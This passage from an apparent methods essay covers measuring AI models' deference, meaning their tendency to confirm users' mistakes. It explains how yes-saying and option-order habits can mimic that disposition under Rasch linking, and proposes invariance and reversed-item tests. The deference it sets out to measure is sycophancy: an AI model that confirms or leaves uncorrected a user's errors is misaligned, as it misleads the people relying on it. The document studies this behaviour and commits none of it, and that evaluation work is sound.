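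The panel was limited mostly to open-weight models, which made up 46 of the 56 and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Half of those had no more than 7.5 billion. The ten proprietary models showed about half as much bias on average as the open-weight ones, but still more than people did. All the models were tested only at temperature zero. The newest models may show less bias on realistic choices, but an evaluator should measure this rather than assume it.

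### How a habit passes for a disposition

Meyer and colleagues found that some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. A habit of agreeing is a familiar case of this bias, and linking can leave it unchanged.

Suppose model A, whose true deference is 0, also has a habit of saying "yes" that adds 1 logit to that answer, and model B, whose true deference is 1, has a habit of saying "no" that adds half a logit. On the Sydney item, the deferential answer is "yes". An evaluator could reverse the item by having the user write, "I'm sure the capital is Sydney, but my colleague wrote Canberra. Is she right?" The deferential answer is now "no", so A's habit lowers its score instead of raising it.

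| Anchors | Model A's estimated θ | Model B's estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential answer always "yes" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Deferential answer always "no" | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Five "yes" items and one "no" item | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half of each | 0 | 1.0 |

If "yes" is the deferential answer on every anchor, model A's habit of saying yes makes it look more deferential than model B. The gap is half a logit on every anchor, so the Rasch formula fits perfectly and checks for differential item functioning (DIF) detect no problem. If a whole panel shares the habit, linking carries its effect over, as it does the effect of a system prompt.

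Balanced anchors cancel the habit if it is equally strong on both kinds of item and the two sets have similar discriminations. The evaluator can also estimate the habit's size as half the difference between the "yes" and "no" estimates, which for A is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) found that an index of the tendency to agree with statements correlated at 0.44 to 0.64 with one of the paper's main factors, which centres on statements about overwhelm and poor self-regulation. The index therefore shares between a fifth and two-fifths of its variance with that factor. The index is rough because the questionnaire had only two pairs of opposite statements for checking agreement.

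Tests that ask models to choose between two courses of action have a similar weakness. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on scenarios about cultural values in which neither option was wrong. The models' ranking held up across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even though their scores sometimes shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But the scored option came second in 129 of the 141 items where a word-based check could identify it, and the order never changed in the main test. A model that preferred the second option by 1 logit would gain about 0.83 logits on average over those items, whatever its values. Didenko and colleagues say that a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have its sample size or effect sizes. They plan to rerun some models with both orders.

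A stable slot preference would also produce a stable ranking, so a repeatable ranking doesn't distinguish it from a disposition. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, nine models answered seven questionnaires so consistently that the researchers could identify a model from its pattern of answers. Each model therefore has its own way of responding to these questionnaires, but the same trait may not underlie all nine models' answers. The share of items without a valid answer also ranged from 2% to 38%, so the models' scores were based on different sets of items.

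### How much invariance is enough?

An evaluator who compares only AI models can reply that much of this evidence doesn't apply to her. GPT-4 may differ from people in how its answers relate to one another and still resemble other language models, and she can estimate all the item parameters from AI models alone. This is a good reply to the GPT-4 demonstration, but it doesn't answer Meyer and colleagues, whose positive correlations come from the models' own answers without any human comparison.

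Similarity among models also needs evidence. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer could raise a model's overall score by training it on law. That model's score would then mean something different from the others' scores. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls comparisons between AI models "equally demanding" when researchers interpret the difference as a difference in an underlying trait.

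But full invariance may not be necessary. *Revising the self-report strengths and difficulties questionnaire for cross-country comparisons* describes the usual compromise, partial invariance. The researchers let the parameters of misfitting items differ between countries, one item at a time, and compare average trait levels using the items that still match. This resembles dropping drifted anchors and also assumes that the remaining items are the stable ones. With three model families, the items linking the first and second may end up being about factual mistakes, and those linking the second and third about bad plans. The three comparisons would then concern different kinds of deference. Using the same anchors for all the families avoids this but leaves fewer anchors.

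Some survey researchers think that strict invariance is too demanding a requirement. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much apparent non-invariance in international surveys comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. This can happen under the Rasch formula, where a rise of 1 logit in θ takes a model from 50% to 73% when it starts at an item's location, but only from 95% to 98% when it starts 3 logits above. A linear analysis would therefore find a much smaller loading in a group near the top of the scale than in a group near the item's location, even though the item works identically in both.

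Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that methods for ordered categories already deal with this. They are right for AI dispositions, because the Rasch formula and the 2PL work in log-odds. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) say in *Against the Mainstream* that their own criticism applies especially to the standard form of the analysis.

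The disagreement about external validity matters more here. Welzel and colleagues would judge comparability by whether scores relate to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues object that this check already assumes comparable scores. Suppose θ correlates at 0.8, within each panel, with how often models confirm mistakes in real conversations. If the link places all of panel Y's models 1 logit too high, both correlations will still be 0.8, so they won't reveal the error.

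A better test is to compare the real rates at the same θ. If models at θ = 0.5 confirm 30% of real mistakes in one panel and 15% in the other, their θ values don't have the same practical meaning. If the rates match along the whole scale, the levels are comparable for that purpose, even if a few anchors fail a strict test. The two panels' conversations must contain similar mistakes, because otherwise differences between the conversations could affect the comparison.

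She could also give up the claim about dispositions and report only which model makes the scored choice more often. Sühr and colleagues accept that a benchmark can rank models usefully without measuring a trait. If the models took different forms, though, she would still need θ to predict the missing answers, and those predictions would be poor if the items work differently in different models.

### Tests of a common disposition

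A first check is to calibrate the same items separately in each model family and compare their order. A pure habit of saying "yes" raises the log-odds of every "yes" item equally, so it can't produce an order among them. If the order is similar across unrelated families, the models are probably responding to the items' content.

Chance error lowers the correlation between two calibrations even when the true locations are identical. If the true locations have a standard deviation of 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.7, which is typical for ten models with one answer each, the correlation will be only about 0.67. The shared order may also come from ability rather than disposition. To rule that out, the evaluator can first ask each question without pressing the model to agree, and keep only the mistakes that every model can correct.

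Reversed items test for response habits. She estimates each model's θ once from the "yes" items and once from the "no" items, scoring the deferential answer as 1 in both. The two sets of estimates should have a strong positive correlation, and each model's two values should be close. In Meyer and colleagues' analysis, a trait produced a negative correlation because they used the answers before reversing the scores. With 40 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.77, so a small panel can reveal a severe habit but can't show that none exists. For choices between two plans, the equivalent test is to swap the order and labels of the options.

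Reversed wording doesn't remove a wish to look good, because the flattering answer reverses too. Matched forced choices are one remedy for that.

One dominant dimension in the answers to balanced items would also support a common disposition, particularly if separate model families showed the same dimension, but it isn't enough by itself because other behaviour can look like a strong single trait. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as substitutes for survey respondents, using a ratio that compares correlations between items from different subscales with correlations between items from the same subscale. On average, 67% of subscale pairs failed the test, meaning that the models' answers hardly distinguished traits that the questionnaires treat as separate. Judging by the response logs, this seems to have happened because some models reduced a detailed persona to one general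 direction, such as "hardworking", and some chose a point on the rating scale early and kept using it for similar-looking statements.

The evaluator should also link the panels twice, using a different half of the anchors each time. If 20 independent anchors have item-specific differences with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the two values of *B* should differ by less than about 0.44 logits in 95% of random splits, ignoring sampling noise. But a random split mainly tests precision. In the example of A and B, any two halves of an all-"yes" set would agree perfectly. Splitting by wording, subject or format tests whether the result depends on the kind of item.

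Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition of validity under which the trait must exist and changes in it must cause changes in the test results. They note that researchers can alter a model's training or context and see whether the results change as predicted. This experiment is rarely possible with people. If further training raises a model's deference by d, its log-odds should rise by a × d on every anchor, including anchors that don't resemble the training examples. If the training only strengthened a habit of saying "yes", scores would rise on items where "yes" is the deferential answer and fall on items where "no" is.

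The most demanding test is to predict choices on items that the model hasn't answered. On an all-"yes" form, model A's estimated θ is 1. For a new item at location 0, the Rasch formula then predicts that A will give the deferential answer 73% of the time. A will do so if that answer is "yes", but will give it only 27% of the time if it is "no". The scale adds something to a table of averages only if its predictions are more accurate than two simple guesses, the panel's average rate on the item and the model's own average rate on earlier items.

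The new items should include some that look nothing like the anchors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire written for language models, with about half of its direct statements reversed, and still found a gap between the models' self-reports and their behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite two studies in which models' measured values correlated at about 0.3 or less with their ratings of related actions or their choices in a donation task. For deference, the evaluator could use short yes-or-no anchors to place each model on the scale, then predict how often it will leave a user's mistake uncorrected while editing a long document.
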